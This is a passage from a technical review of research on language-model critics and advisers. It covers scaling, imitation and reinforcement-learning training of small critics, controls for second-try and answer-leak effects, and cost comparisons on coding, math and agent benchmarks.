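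### Whether the gains follow a scaling law

None of these experiments supports a scaling law for the gain from critiques. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts how performance changes with a model's size, training data or training computation. With such a law for critics, developers could calculate how large a critic to buy or train.

The closest precedent comes from Song and colleagues, who had models filter their own answers to mathematics problems. They measured the relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement and averages the results:

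relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Raising accuracy on a question from 40% to 60% gives a relative gap of one third, and raising it from 90% to 95% gives one half. With some ways of checking answers, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pre-training. Song and colleagues conjecture that every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the relative gap, though they expect that amount to differ between model families. They saw no similar trend in the absolute gap.

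This conjecture concerns models that check their own answers. The generator and the verifier grow together in that case, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of a better verifier. The conjecture is also about filtering answers, not revising them.

The trend did not hold for every kind of task either. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, while the 72B model improved from 8.8% to 25.8% correct. A smooth curve fitted to the three smaller models would not have predicted this improvement. On factual questions, the gain from checking stayed below one percentage point at every size.

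Measurements of critics alone suggest diminishing returns from size. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports F1 scores for identifying errors of 12.5%, 29.9% and 45.1% for trained critics of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. F1 is high only if a critic finds most of the real errors and raises few false alarms. Scores rose by about 7.8 points per doubling of size up to 7 billion parameters, and by about 4.5 points per doubling from 7 to 72 billion.

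As the critic grew, each doubling in size added more to the gains from revision on τ-bench but less on UserBench. On τ-bench, moving from the 4B to the 8B critic added 0.7 points, and moving from 8B to 32B added an average of about 1.0 per doubling. On UserBench, the corresponding figures were 2.4 and 0.4. With three critic sizes and margins of error of several points, many different curves would fit these results equally well.

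A useful law would also have to account for the actor, since the same critic helps some actors more than others. Fitting it would require testing critics of many sizes with actors of many sizes on several kinds of task. Song and colleagues similarly noted that finding the best verifier for each generator might take a combinatorially large number of experiments.

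## Whether training can make up for a critic's smaller size

Gandhi and colleagues paired two Qwen coding agents with different critics. Untrained critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters barely helped the agents, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised both agents' success rates by about 18 points. Opus costs far more to run, so developers would like to train a small critic to use instead. The two main methods are to train it to imitate a stronger critic, or to use reinforcement learning to reward it according to how well the actor does after reading its critiques.

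### Learning from a stronger critic

Gandhi and colleagues used Opus as the teacher. Every five or ten actions, their critic reads the task, the start of the agent's trajectory, the latest steps and its own earlier comments. If the trajectory is too long, the software cuts steps from the middle. The critic then checks for 12 kinds of error, in three groups:

- errors over the task: breaking its requirements, stepping outside the agent's role, repeating finished steps or failing to notice that the work is done;
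- errors of reasoning: misunderstanding the problem, choosing an unsuitable tool, inventing facts or misreading information;
- errors of coordination: losing focus, pursuing an irrelevant goal, forgetting earlier findings or checking the work poorly.

For each error it finds, the critic writes a sentence of evidence and a sentence on how to recover. It then says whether the agent is on track and gives one or two sentences of general guidance. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic is also prompted to recommend submitting any useful work before time runs out.

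The prompt forbids the critic to write commands or code, propose a technical approach or say where in the code to look. The reasoning is that the agent is the better programmer and might do worse if it followed a small model's specific instructions. An 8B critic trained on critiques without such details beat one trained on detailed critiques by only 1.2 and 0.6 points for the two Qwen agents, or 6 and 3 problems out of 500. Opus itself helped more when it could give details, partly because the agents copied its code. The trained critics sometimes broke the rule, and in one published example the critic named the file and line where it thought the fault lay.

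Training has six steps:

1. Two agents, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B, attempt 500 training problems, and Opus writes a critique after every five actions.
2. A filter removes critiques in the wrong format. It keeps critiques from failed runs, because the failure may be the agent's fault.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B to reproduce the remaining critiques.
4. The fine-tuned critic comments on further runs, writing ten critiques at each point.
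5. Opus picks the best and the worst of the ten. The pair stays in the training data only if the best critique is both correct and clear and the worst is not.
6. Preference optimisation trains the critic to favour the better critique of each pair.

The last three steps are there because the critic learned to spot errors through imitation better than it learned to give advice. After step 3, it largely agreed with Opus about which errors were present. But in a sample of 132 critiques, another model judged only 29% of the small critic's guidance to be both correct and specific, compared with 67% for Opus. A further 53% of the small critic's guidance was broadly correct but too vague.

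In step 6, training maximises the average over all pairs of

log σ( β · [ log(π(c⁺) / π₀(c⁺)) − log(π(c⁻) / π₀(c⁻)) ] )

Here c⁺ is the better critique and c⁻ the worse one, π is the probability the critic now gives each, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly each pair counts. If training doubles the probability of the better critique and halves that of the worse one, the bracketed expression rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39.

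### Results for six coding agents

The agents stayed frozen and worked on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage they solved:

| Agent | No critic | 4B, untrained | 4B, imitation | 4B, imitation and preferences | 8B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
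| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

On average, the untrained 4B critic added 1.9 points. Imitation training added another 5.9, and preference training another 2.5. Doubling the critic's size after imitation added 1.8 points, slightly less than preference training did. But for the two Qwen agents, the fully trained 4B critic provided only about a third of the gain that its teacher, Opus, did.

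Training the critic made the largest difference when the agent was GPT-OSS-120B. The untrained critic lowered the agent's success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained critic raised it to 34.8%. With the untrained critic, the agent submitted a solution in every run, but the share of solutions that changed at least one of the right files fell from 57% to 47%, possibly because the critic hurried the agent into submitting. With the trained critic, the share was 76%.

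Some of the other gains come from getting agents to submit at all. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 36% of runs alone and in 79% with the fully trained 4B critic, but the share of its submissions that were correct fell from 60% to 45%, so its whole gain could come from submitting more often. For the other five agents, that share rose by 5 to 14 points, so the critic did more than prompt them to submit. The untrained critic serves as a control because it received the same instruction about submitting, and the fully trained 4B critic beat it by 8.3 points on average.

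Gandhi and colleagues tried two critique intervals for each pairing and reported the better score. If the intervals were equally good, this would inflate a score by little more than one point on average, which is too little to explain the main result. Even the smallest headline gain, 5.6 points for Qwen3-32B, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 8.4 points.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Both faults also affect runs without a critic, so they distort the scores more than the differences between scores. All six agents are also far weaker than the strongest models of December 2026.

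A more direct concern is that the critic may have learned about the particular programs used in the test. Its training problems came from the same code repositories as the test problems, although no problem appeared in both sets. A test on 300 problems in languages other than Python, none of which the critic had seen in training, partly addresses this concern. The 8B critic raised success from 9.7% to 11.7% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 1.3% to 3.3% for Qwen3-32B. Each gain is only six problems, less than half of what the same critic added on SWE-bench Verified.

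The coding critic transferred better between agents. Five of the six agents had supplied none of its training trajectories, and the largest gains were among those five. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' writing experiment, in which a small critic beat a much larger one only when it had trained with the actor it later advised. But Kim and colleagues rewarded their critic for one actor's revisions, while the coding critic learned only from Opus's assessments of trajectories.

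The small critic was also cheap to run. For the two Qwen agents, the agent and the 8B critic together cost 3 to 4 cents per problem, compared with 17 to 27 cents with Opus as critic. Adding the 8B critic reduced the total cost for Qwen3-Next-80B from 8 cents to 3, because the agent finished in fewer steps. These figures don't include the cost of training, for which Opus wrote thousands of critiques.

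### Rewarding the critic for the actor's result

Reinforcement learning can train a critic without a stronger one to copy. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to train an open-weight critic, which they call an adviser, to steer commercial models whose weights they could not change. For complex tasks, they trained the adviser much as Kim and colleagues trained their critic. The adviser writes several critiques of one attempt, the actor revises the attempt once for each critique, and reinforcement learning favours the critiques with above-average rewards. The reward here is just the revision's score.

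The adviser learns only from tasks that the actor solves with some critiques and not with others, because otherwise every critique earns the same reward. The actor's ability therefore limits what the adviser can be taught. The reward is also noisy. If a critique leads to a correct revision 60% of the time, the reward of 1 or 0 from a single revision has a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging the rewards from eight revisions would cut that to 0.17, but Asawa and colleagues found such averaging too expensive.

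Training the adviser with a cheap actor and then giving it to a better one also kept costs down. One task was to calculate a person's tax from their details and the full filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of the cases right alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. When the trained adviser worked with GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The two actors started with similar accuracy and the more capable one gained more, which fits the view that the actor's ability to use criticism matters.

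However, the tax test had only 25 cases, all of the easiest kind, and GPT-5.2's gain was between four and five cases. The rough method used earlier for τ-bench gives a margin of error of about 23 points for a test this small. The true margin should be narrower because the actor faced the same cases with and without advice, but a new set of 25 could still give a very different gain.

The adviser for coding agents had a different goal, which was to save steps. A solved problem earned

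0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − steps) / 40

and an unsolved one earned nothing, so a repair in 10 steps earned 0.875 and one in 30 steps earned 0.625. On 49 problems from a single Python library, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61.2% alone, in 19.1 steps on average. An untrained adviser cut this to 13.7 steps but lowered the success rate to 52.6%. The trained adviser restored the original success rate and needed 14.4 steps. With the same adviser, the stronger Gemini 3 Pro took 26.3 steps instead of 31.7 and solved as many problems as before. The adviser had learned, among other things, to have the agent search the code for a relevant term instead of listing the contents of folders.

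### Teaching a critic when to object

In both the tax and the coding tests, the untrained adviser did harm and training removed it. A reward based only on the actor's result is a crude way to achieve this, according to Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*. They trained a 3B critic on mathematics word problems with three different rewards and watched what it learned:

- With a reward for every correct revision, the critic became too cautious. It protected correct answers but got little better at having wrong ones repaired.
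- A reward for the change in correctness between the first answer and the revision had the same effect.
- With a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for leaving a correct one intact, the critic became too aggressive. More wrong answers were put right, but the critic failed to reduce the number of correct ones that the actor spoiled.

In all three cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for judging correctly whether the answer is right. In the second, it earns 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct judgement, with a penalty for drifting far from the first-stage critic.

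*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also began with judgement and then added a reward for revision. The actor revises eight times for each critique, and the added reward is the share of correct revisions, given only if the critic has rightly rejected a wrong answer. A third method, CTRL, rewards only the revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) developed it for programming, where the critic is rewarded if the revised program passes all its tests.

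The table gives the accuracy of the actor's first answers and of its revisions after one critique. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and MATH contains competition mathematics problems.

| Method | Model used for both critic and actor | Test | First answer (%) | Revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | CodeContests | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 36.9 | 48.6 |
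| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| RefCritic | Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 21.2 |
| RefCritic | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | 49.1 | 56.3 |

In every row, the critic and the actor began as the same model, so these results show that training improves a critic that starts out equal to the actor. They do not yet show that training can make up for a critic's smaller size.

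For Critique-RL, the gains from reinforcement learning are also smaller than the table suggests. The actor was first trained to revise on 12,000 examples, and a critic with only supervised fine-tuning already brought the 3B model to 44.2%. Reinforcement learning added the last 4.4 points. Xi and colleagues also reported the best result from each training run. Reinforcement learning improved the critic's judgement more clearly. On MATH, the 3B critic with only fine-tuning judged 66.5% of answers correctly, hardly better than the 63.1% it would have scored by calling every answer wrong. After both stages of reinforcement learning, it reached 82.8%.

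Tang and colleagues separated the two parts of the reward, for judgement and for revision, more cleanly. With Qwen2.5-14B on AIME 2025, the actor scored 15.0% when its critic had only imitated a larger model. Rewarding the critic for judgement alone raised this to 18.5%. More training of the same kind raised it to 19.6%, while the same amount of training with the revision reward added raised it to 21.2%. For the stronger DeepSeek model, the revision reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on two other mathematics tests. Most of the benefit came from learning to judge. This makes sense in their set-up, because the actor revises only the answers that the critic rejects, so a critic that stops rejecting correct answers no longer causes the actor to spoil them.

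The critics also reasoned at greater length after training. The Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the DeepSeek critic's from 3,000 to 8,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using more computation on each critique, and a developer could get part of that benefit by choosing a model that already reasons at length.

### Training compared with size

Jiang and colleagues, who tested critics of customer-service and travel agents, trained an 8B critic without a stronger critic as teacher. They had Claude 4 Sonnet attempt each training task five times and kept those it failed at least twice. Claude then tried these again with the untrained 8B critic. When a conversation ended in success and the critic had objected to something along the way, they trained the critic on its own comments from that conversation.

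The trained 8B critic averaged 65.5% on τ-bench, compared with 63.2% for the untrained 8B critic and 65.3% for an untrained 32B critic. On UserBench, the three scored 41.8, 38.0 and 38.8 respectively. Training seems to have helped the 8B critic at least as much as quadrupling its size. The τ-bench figures are weak evidence, though, because the 32B critic's lead over the untrained 8B critic was within the margin of error. On UserBench, the trained critic's 3.8-point lead over its untrained version is at the edge of the margin, and its 2.9-point lead over the 32B critic is probably within it.

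A trained 32B critic is missing from this comparison, and without it nobody can tell whether training replaces size or adds to it. The coding experiment allows a small check, because Gandhi and colleagues tested both of their critic sizes before and after imitation with the two Qwen agents:

| Agent | Gain from imitation at 4B | Gain from imitation at 8B | Gain from doubling size, untrained | Gain from doubling size, after imitation |
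|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With both agents, the larger critic learned more from the same training, as one would expect if a larger model has more capacity to learn from the teacher. The differences are only a few points, so confirming the pattern would require testing critics further apart in size.

The best test of a trained critic that is weaker than its actor comes from CTRL. On CodeContests, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 7.9% of the problems alone and GPT-4o solved 20.6%, a capability gap of about 13 points. Xie and colleagues trained the Qwen critic only with Qwen as the actor, then had it criticise GPT-4o for up to five rounds:

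| Critic of GPT-4o on CodeContests | Solved after five rounds (%) | Wrong answers repaired (% of all problems) | Correct answers spoiled (% of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 19.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen, trained with CTRL | 25.5 | 7.9 | 3.0 |

The trained weaker critic helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4o's own critiques did. Training raised the critic's recovery rate (r) from 6.6% to 9.9% and cut its disruption rate (d) from 31% to 15%. A critic helps when the actor's failure rate is above d / (r + d), and training lowered this threshold from 82% to 60%. GPT-4o failed 79% of the problems, so the critic did slight harm before training and helped after it.

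This success was limited to CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o scored 34.1% after five rounds with the trained critic and 35.5% with the untrained one. On a test of simpler programs, the trained critic added only 0.3 points. GPT-4o and the critic were about equally capable on these two tests, so only the CodeContests result involves a real capability gap. That gap may have narrowed during training. A model that practises finding faults in programs and proposing repairs may become a better programmer, and the 7.9% score was measured before training. Running the trained critic on the problems by itself would show how much weaker than GPT-4o it still was.

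RefCritic provides less evidence about stronger actors, because it never gave them critiques. It used its 14B critic with QwQ-32B and other larger models only to discard answers that the critic judged wrong, before taking a majority vote on the rest. With 32 answers per problem, this raised QwQ's accuracy by 1.5 points over a plain majority vote.

Xie and colleagues chose a 32B critic because of a preliminary test with untrained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, in which the critics could see the results of running the code. Their figures do not support their conclusion that critics less capable than their actors typically make results worse. When the critic was the smaller model, the number of problems solved changed by −9%, 0% and +30% in the three possible pairings. Each actor's percentages are all multiples of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh, which suggests that each actor solved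 only about ten problems to begin with, so a change of 9% would be a single problem.

### What the training supplies

Training teaches a small critic, in part, to write critiques in a usable form. Before training, only 43% of the 8B coding critic's outputs followed the required format, and 19% contained invented commands. Of its 354 objections, 330 were that the agent had failed to verify its work. In one case it told the agent to run a test script that the agent had never set up, and the agent submitted a corrupted file. After imitation training, 86% of the outputs followed the format and none contained invented commands. A stricter prompt, or software that enforces the format, might achieve some of this without training.

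Well-formed critiques do not always lead to better revisions, though. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on critiques by a 32B model, the share of answers it judged correctly on AIME 2025 rose from 52% to 81%, but the actor's revisions were only half a point more accurate than after self-critique. They found that the critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning and gave vague advice. The 81% may also overstate the critic's skill. The actor answers about 14% of these problems correctly, so if the sample of answers was typical, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 86%.

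Training a critic to imitate Opus worked much better, adding 5.9 points on average for coding agents. This is probably because Opus's critiques reflected judgement that the agents lacked, whereas a 32B model's critiques offered less to learn from. If so, the small critic's success is poor evidence that weak critics suffice, because the critic gives the actor some of a stronger model's ability. The tasks differ too much to be sure, but training the coding critic on critiques by a model no better than the agents would settle the question.

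Reinforcement learning does not need a stronger teacher, but it does need known answers. The tax cases, competition problems and programs all came with a way to check the result, and Jiang and colleagues had to know which conversations had succeeded. In CTRL, training a critic with test results helped as much as showing them to an untrained critic. Both critics raised Qwen's score on CodeContests to 11.8%, although the trained one could not see the results when it wrote its critiques. Like Jin and colleagues' filter, this kind of training cannot be used on tasks that no one can check. For those, a developer would have to train the critic on checkable tasks and hope that the skill carries over. RefCritic gives modest evidence that it does. Its critics were trained only on mathematics, and the DeepSeek version raised its actor's score on LiveCodeBench from 51.0% to 54.1%. But self-critique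 reached 52.4%, and on GPQA the gain was 0.6 points.

Training can also give a critic knowledge that the actor does not have. The clearest example is a test by Asawa and colleagues in which the actor, GPT-4o mini, wrote reviews for particular people without being told what length each preferred. A 7B adviser learned from the rewards alone that one person wanted about 10 words and another 1,000, and it raised the actor's score to 0.94 out of 1. A more capable actor could not have guessed these preferences. But the adviser wrote its instructions before the actor began, so this was advice rather than criticism.

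The same is true of the test of translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. Advice from a trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a scale that measures similarity to a reference translation. GPT-5 scored 46.2 without advice and 47.8 with the same adviser. On competition mathematics, where the 7B adviser had no useful knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked, training the adviser brought no significant gain. An adviser that helps by supplying knowledge can thus become redundant when a better actor arrives, unless that knowledge is private.

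If the actor's weights are available, training the actor itself may be the better choice. Asawa and colleagues found that a 7B actor scored 31.2 on Kalamang before any training, 39.0 with a 3B adviser trained for it, and 42.4 when the actor was trained directly.

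## How much of the improvement comes from the critique itself

When an actor does better with a critic, the critique is only one possible cause. The actor also had a second try at the task, and the two models together used more computation than the actor would have used alone. A capable critic may also have handed over the solution instead of criticising the attempt. Each of these distorts comparisons between weak and strong critics in its own way:

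- A second try is worth the same to an actor whichever critic it has. It adds an equal amount to every critic's gain, so a less useful critic looks closer to a more useful one than it is.
- Extra computation favours the strong critic, because a larger model spends more on every token. For the price of one strong critique, a weak critic could write many, or the actor could make more attempts.
- Only a critic that can solve the task can hand over a correct solution. If it does, the experiment measures how well the critic solves problems, not how well it criticises.

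### How known answers inflated early gains

These problems came up in early research on self-correction, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined methods reported to produce large gains. In two of them, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision once the answer was right. The model therefore revised only wrong answers, which made the disruption rate zero by design, so any recovery counted as a gain.

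Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds with the answer key, then without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
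| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, scores fell in every case where they had risen with it. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing at random among those not yet rejected would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds. Almost all of the model's gain with the key could therefore have come from guessing.

Huang and colleagues also found the other two distortions. In one method, several copies of a model debated their answers and scored 83.0% on the mathematics test after nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so the extra computation helped more without the debate. In a writing test with constraints, the feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in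 the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes their conclusion, arguing that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. But Huang and colleagues had tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, with a prompt that allowed that the answer might be correct, and both models still lost accuracy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which prompts count as unbiased. All these models are far weaker than those of December 2026.

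Researchers have since become more careful about leaks. *In-Place Feedback* (2025), for example, masks correct answers, following *Feedback Friction*. Masking removes the answer itself, but a critic that has seen the answer can still hint at it. A comment such as "check whether the total should be larger" doesn't state the answer, but the critic may have based it on the answer key.

### What a second try is worth

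Kim and colleagues ran the most complete second-pass controls. Qwen3-8B revised the same WritingBench drafts, scored out of 100, with different kinds of feedback. In one control, it received no critique. In another, it received the same generic request for every draft, to improve its clarity, relevance and so on. In a third, it received a critique that the trained 8B critic had written for a different draft. The results include every revision, even those that made the draft worse.

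| Feedback | Gain | Gain beyond the generic critique |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 | −0.04 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 | – |
| Trained critic's critique of another draft | +0.55 | −0.46 |
| Matching critique, untrained 120B critic | +1.49 | +0.48 |
| Matching critique, 8B critic rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 | +0.89 |
| Matching critique, 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 | +1.10 |
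| Matching critique, 8B critic trained with TAISCORE | +2.78 | +1.77 |

The generic critique was the strongest control. The best critic's gain was 1.77 points larger, and this difference was about 64% of its total gain, so the critique's content mattered. The actor could have achieved the rest by revising without specific advice.

The 120B critic does much worse by this measure, because only about a third of its gain is beyond what the control achieved. The trained 8B critic's total gain was 1.9 times the 120B critic's, but its gain beyond the control was 3.7 times as large, so an experiment without the control would have greatly understated the difference between them.

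The critiques of other drafts came from the same critic and had the same style, but the actor improved its drafts less with them than with no critique, probably because it followed some of the irrelevant advice. These swapped critiques are a poor baseline because their results combine the harm of bad advice with the value of a second try. Compared with them, the matching critique would seem to add 2.23 points, rather than the 1.77 it adds over revising with no critique.

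Kim and colleagues ran these controls with one actor and one kind of task, but the effect of a second try varies across actors and tasks. Huang and colleagues' models lost accuracy when they revised their reasoning, whereas Yu and colleagues' strongest Llama actor improved most of its answers without a critique. On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised the score of Jin and colleagues' actor. Researchers therefore need to repeat these controls for each actor and task they test.

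### Strategic advice and ready-made code

The largest gains in the coding experiments came from Claude Opus 4.6, which could probably have solved many of the problems itself. Gandhi and colleagues tested it both with their usual high-level prompt and with a detailed one that allowed code and commands. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and, as a measure of whether the agent was working in the right place, the percentage for which it changed at least one of the right files:

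| Agent | Measure | No critic | Opus, high-level | Opus, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Solved | 8.8 | 26.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Right file changed | 49.2 | 67.8 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Solved | 20.0 | 38.2 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Right file changed | 69.8 | 81.4 | 85.0 |

Interrupting the agents and telling them to reconsider accounts for little of this improvement. The untrained 4B critic interrupted the same two agents with the same high-level prompt and added at most 1.4 points.

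Copying the critic's code explains more of the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues examined 50 problems on which Opus had commented every five actions. In 23 of them, the agent with detailed advice copied at least 30% of the lines in its final patch (the code changes it submitted) directly from the critic. With high-level advice, it did so in only one. The agent solved 32 of the 50 problems with detailed advice and 22 with high-level advice, so copying was common enough to account for the whole difference. However, the sample was evidently easier than the full benchmark, and copying may help less on harder problems.

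The file measurements are consistent with this. For Qwen3-32B, the share of problems in which the agent edited a correct file rose 18.6 points with high-level advice and only 4.8 more when details were added. But the details raised the share of problems solved by 13.8 points. They seem to have helped mainly when the agent had already found the right file and still needed the right code.

In one case, Opus wrote out the old and new versions of a faulty function, and the agent copied the new one and solved the problem. In another, Opus suggested either changing the existing code or adding a new class. The agent chose the new class and wrote 46 lines around it, but the correct fix did not need a new class.

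High-level advice is better evidence that criticism itself can help. It added 18 points for each agent with almost no copied code. That is 57% of the gain from detailed advice for Qwen3-32B and 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. However, counting copied lines misses any repair that the critic describes in words, such as advice to copy a dictionary before changing it.

Detailed critiques helped when Opus was the critic, but the small trained critics did slightly better after learning from high-level examples. This is probably because an agent tends to copy specific instructions whether or not they are right. Opus often knew the right code, but a small critic that imitates its detailed critiques learns to write confident instructions without gaining the knowledge behind them. A high-level warning that the agent is repeating itself takes less knowledge and is easier to imitate. The evidence for this explanation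 is thin, because the small critics differed by only a few problems and the detailed prompt yielded fewer training examples (3,135 compared with 4,532 in one of the two sets of runs).

A strong model can also supply information that is neither criticism nor a solution. In *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), GPT-5 gathered one kind of information about a software problem and GPT-4o then tried to solve it. Information about the fault's location raised GPT-4o's success rate by 12 points, and a way to reproduce the bug raised it by 26. This was also the most useful kind of information with the three other combinations of models and tests, where it added 19 to 28 points. An agent that can reproduce the bug can check its own repairs, so a critic that provides a way to do so may help a great deal without judging the agent's work.

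For training, the answer alone can be worse than useless. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, a 1.7B student rewrote its wrong mathematics solutions using feedback from a 4B teacher, then learned from the rewrites. The table gives its average score on six tests, taken without feedback:

| Feedback during training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6 |
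| Critique only | 53.7 |
| Generic notice that the solution contains errors | 53.1 |
| Correct answer only | 48.7 |
| No rewriting (ordinary distillation) | 50.1 |

When given only the answer, the student probably learned to state results without deriving them. With the generic notice, the student kept about two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary distillation, which also suggests that much of the benefit came from trying again. But the student presumably still restarted from the last error the teacher had found, and the location of an error is a large part of what a critique provides.

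### What the same money would buy

Opus's list price per token was 110 times the 8B critic's for input and about 140 times for output. With the agent's own costs included, a developer could run an agent with the trained 8B critic five or six times for the price of one run with high-level advice from Opus. The developer would still need a reliable way to pick the best of those runs.

The developer could also drop the weak agent and let Opus do the work. *SWE-bench Verified* (Vals AI, 2026) lists Opus 4.6 alone at 78.2% and $1.22 per problem. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives a score of 75.6% from the benchmark's own leaderboard. Both used the same simple agent software as Gandhi and colleagues. Opus alone solved far more problems than either agent did with its advice, but at several times the cost.

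A fairer comparison fixes the budget. Suppose the developer sends a random share of the problems to Opus and the rest to the weak agent, choosing the share so that the total cost equals that of the agent with Opus as critic:

| Agent and advice | Cost per problem | Solved with Opus as critic (%) | Solved by splitting the problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, high-level | $0.27 | 26.8 | 22 |
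| Qwen3-32B, detailed | $0.34 | 40.6 | 26 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, high-level | $0.17 | 38.2 | 25 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, detailed | $0.24 | 48.0 | 28 |

Using Opus as a critic is ahead in every row. But the costs come from separate experiments with different settings, and the smallest lead would disappear if Opus alone had cost about 89 cents per problem.

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, made the comparison within one experiment. The actor was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the adviser was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. They trained a small controller to decide when to ask for advice, up to four times per task. It earned a point for a solved task and paid a fixed charge for each consultation. The table gives the success rate and the cost of the test, averaged over three runs:

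| Set-up | Python software problems | Command-line tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Advice at every opportunity | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| Advice at learned moments | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Strong model alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

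The strong model alone solved the most tasks in every test, but it cost two to three times as much as well-timed advice. If the developer can't afford that, advice is a good use of the money. For the same money as advice at learned moments, splitting the tasks between the two models would have solved about 32%, 30% and 77% of them. Advice at learned moments beat this by 16, 4 and 17 points, although the 4-point gain could be chance because there were only 50 command-line tasks.

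Timing made much of the difference. On the software and command-line tasks, advice at random moments beat splitting the tasks by only 2 to 3 points. Most experiments on critic size call the critic at fixed points, so if those points suit one critic better than another, the results will reflect the schedule as well as the critics. The actor also ignored some of the advice. On the software problems, a judge model classified this as the main cause of 58% of the failures that remained with learned timing. Sowietzki and colleagues had people check a sample, which confirmed that relevant advice had reached the actor.

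Even this experiment did not test spending the money on the weak model's own reasoning instead. Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 18.0% here at low reasoning effort, but 75.8% at high effort with simpler agent software on the leaderboard that Willison reports. The test sets and software differ, so reasoning effort may explain only part of the gap, but a large part of the adviser's contribution may have been reasoning that the actor was not allowed to do. The results for coding critics raise the same doubt. When Gandhi and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% of the problems alone and 34.8% with a trained critic. When Vals AI set the limit as high as possible, the model solved 33.6% with no critic.

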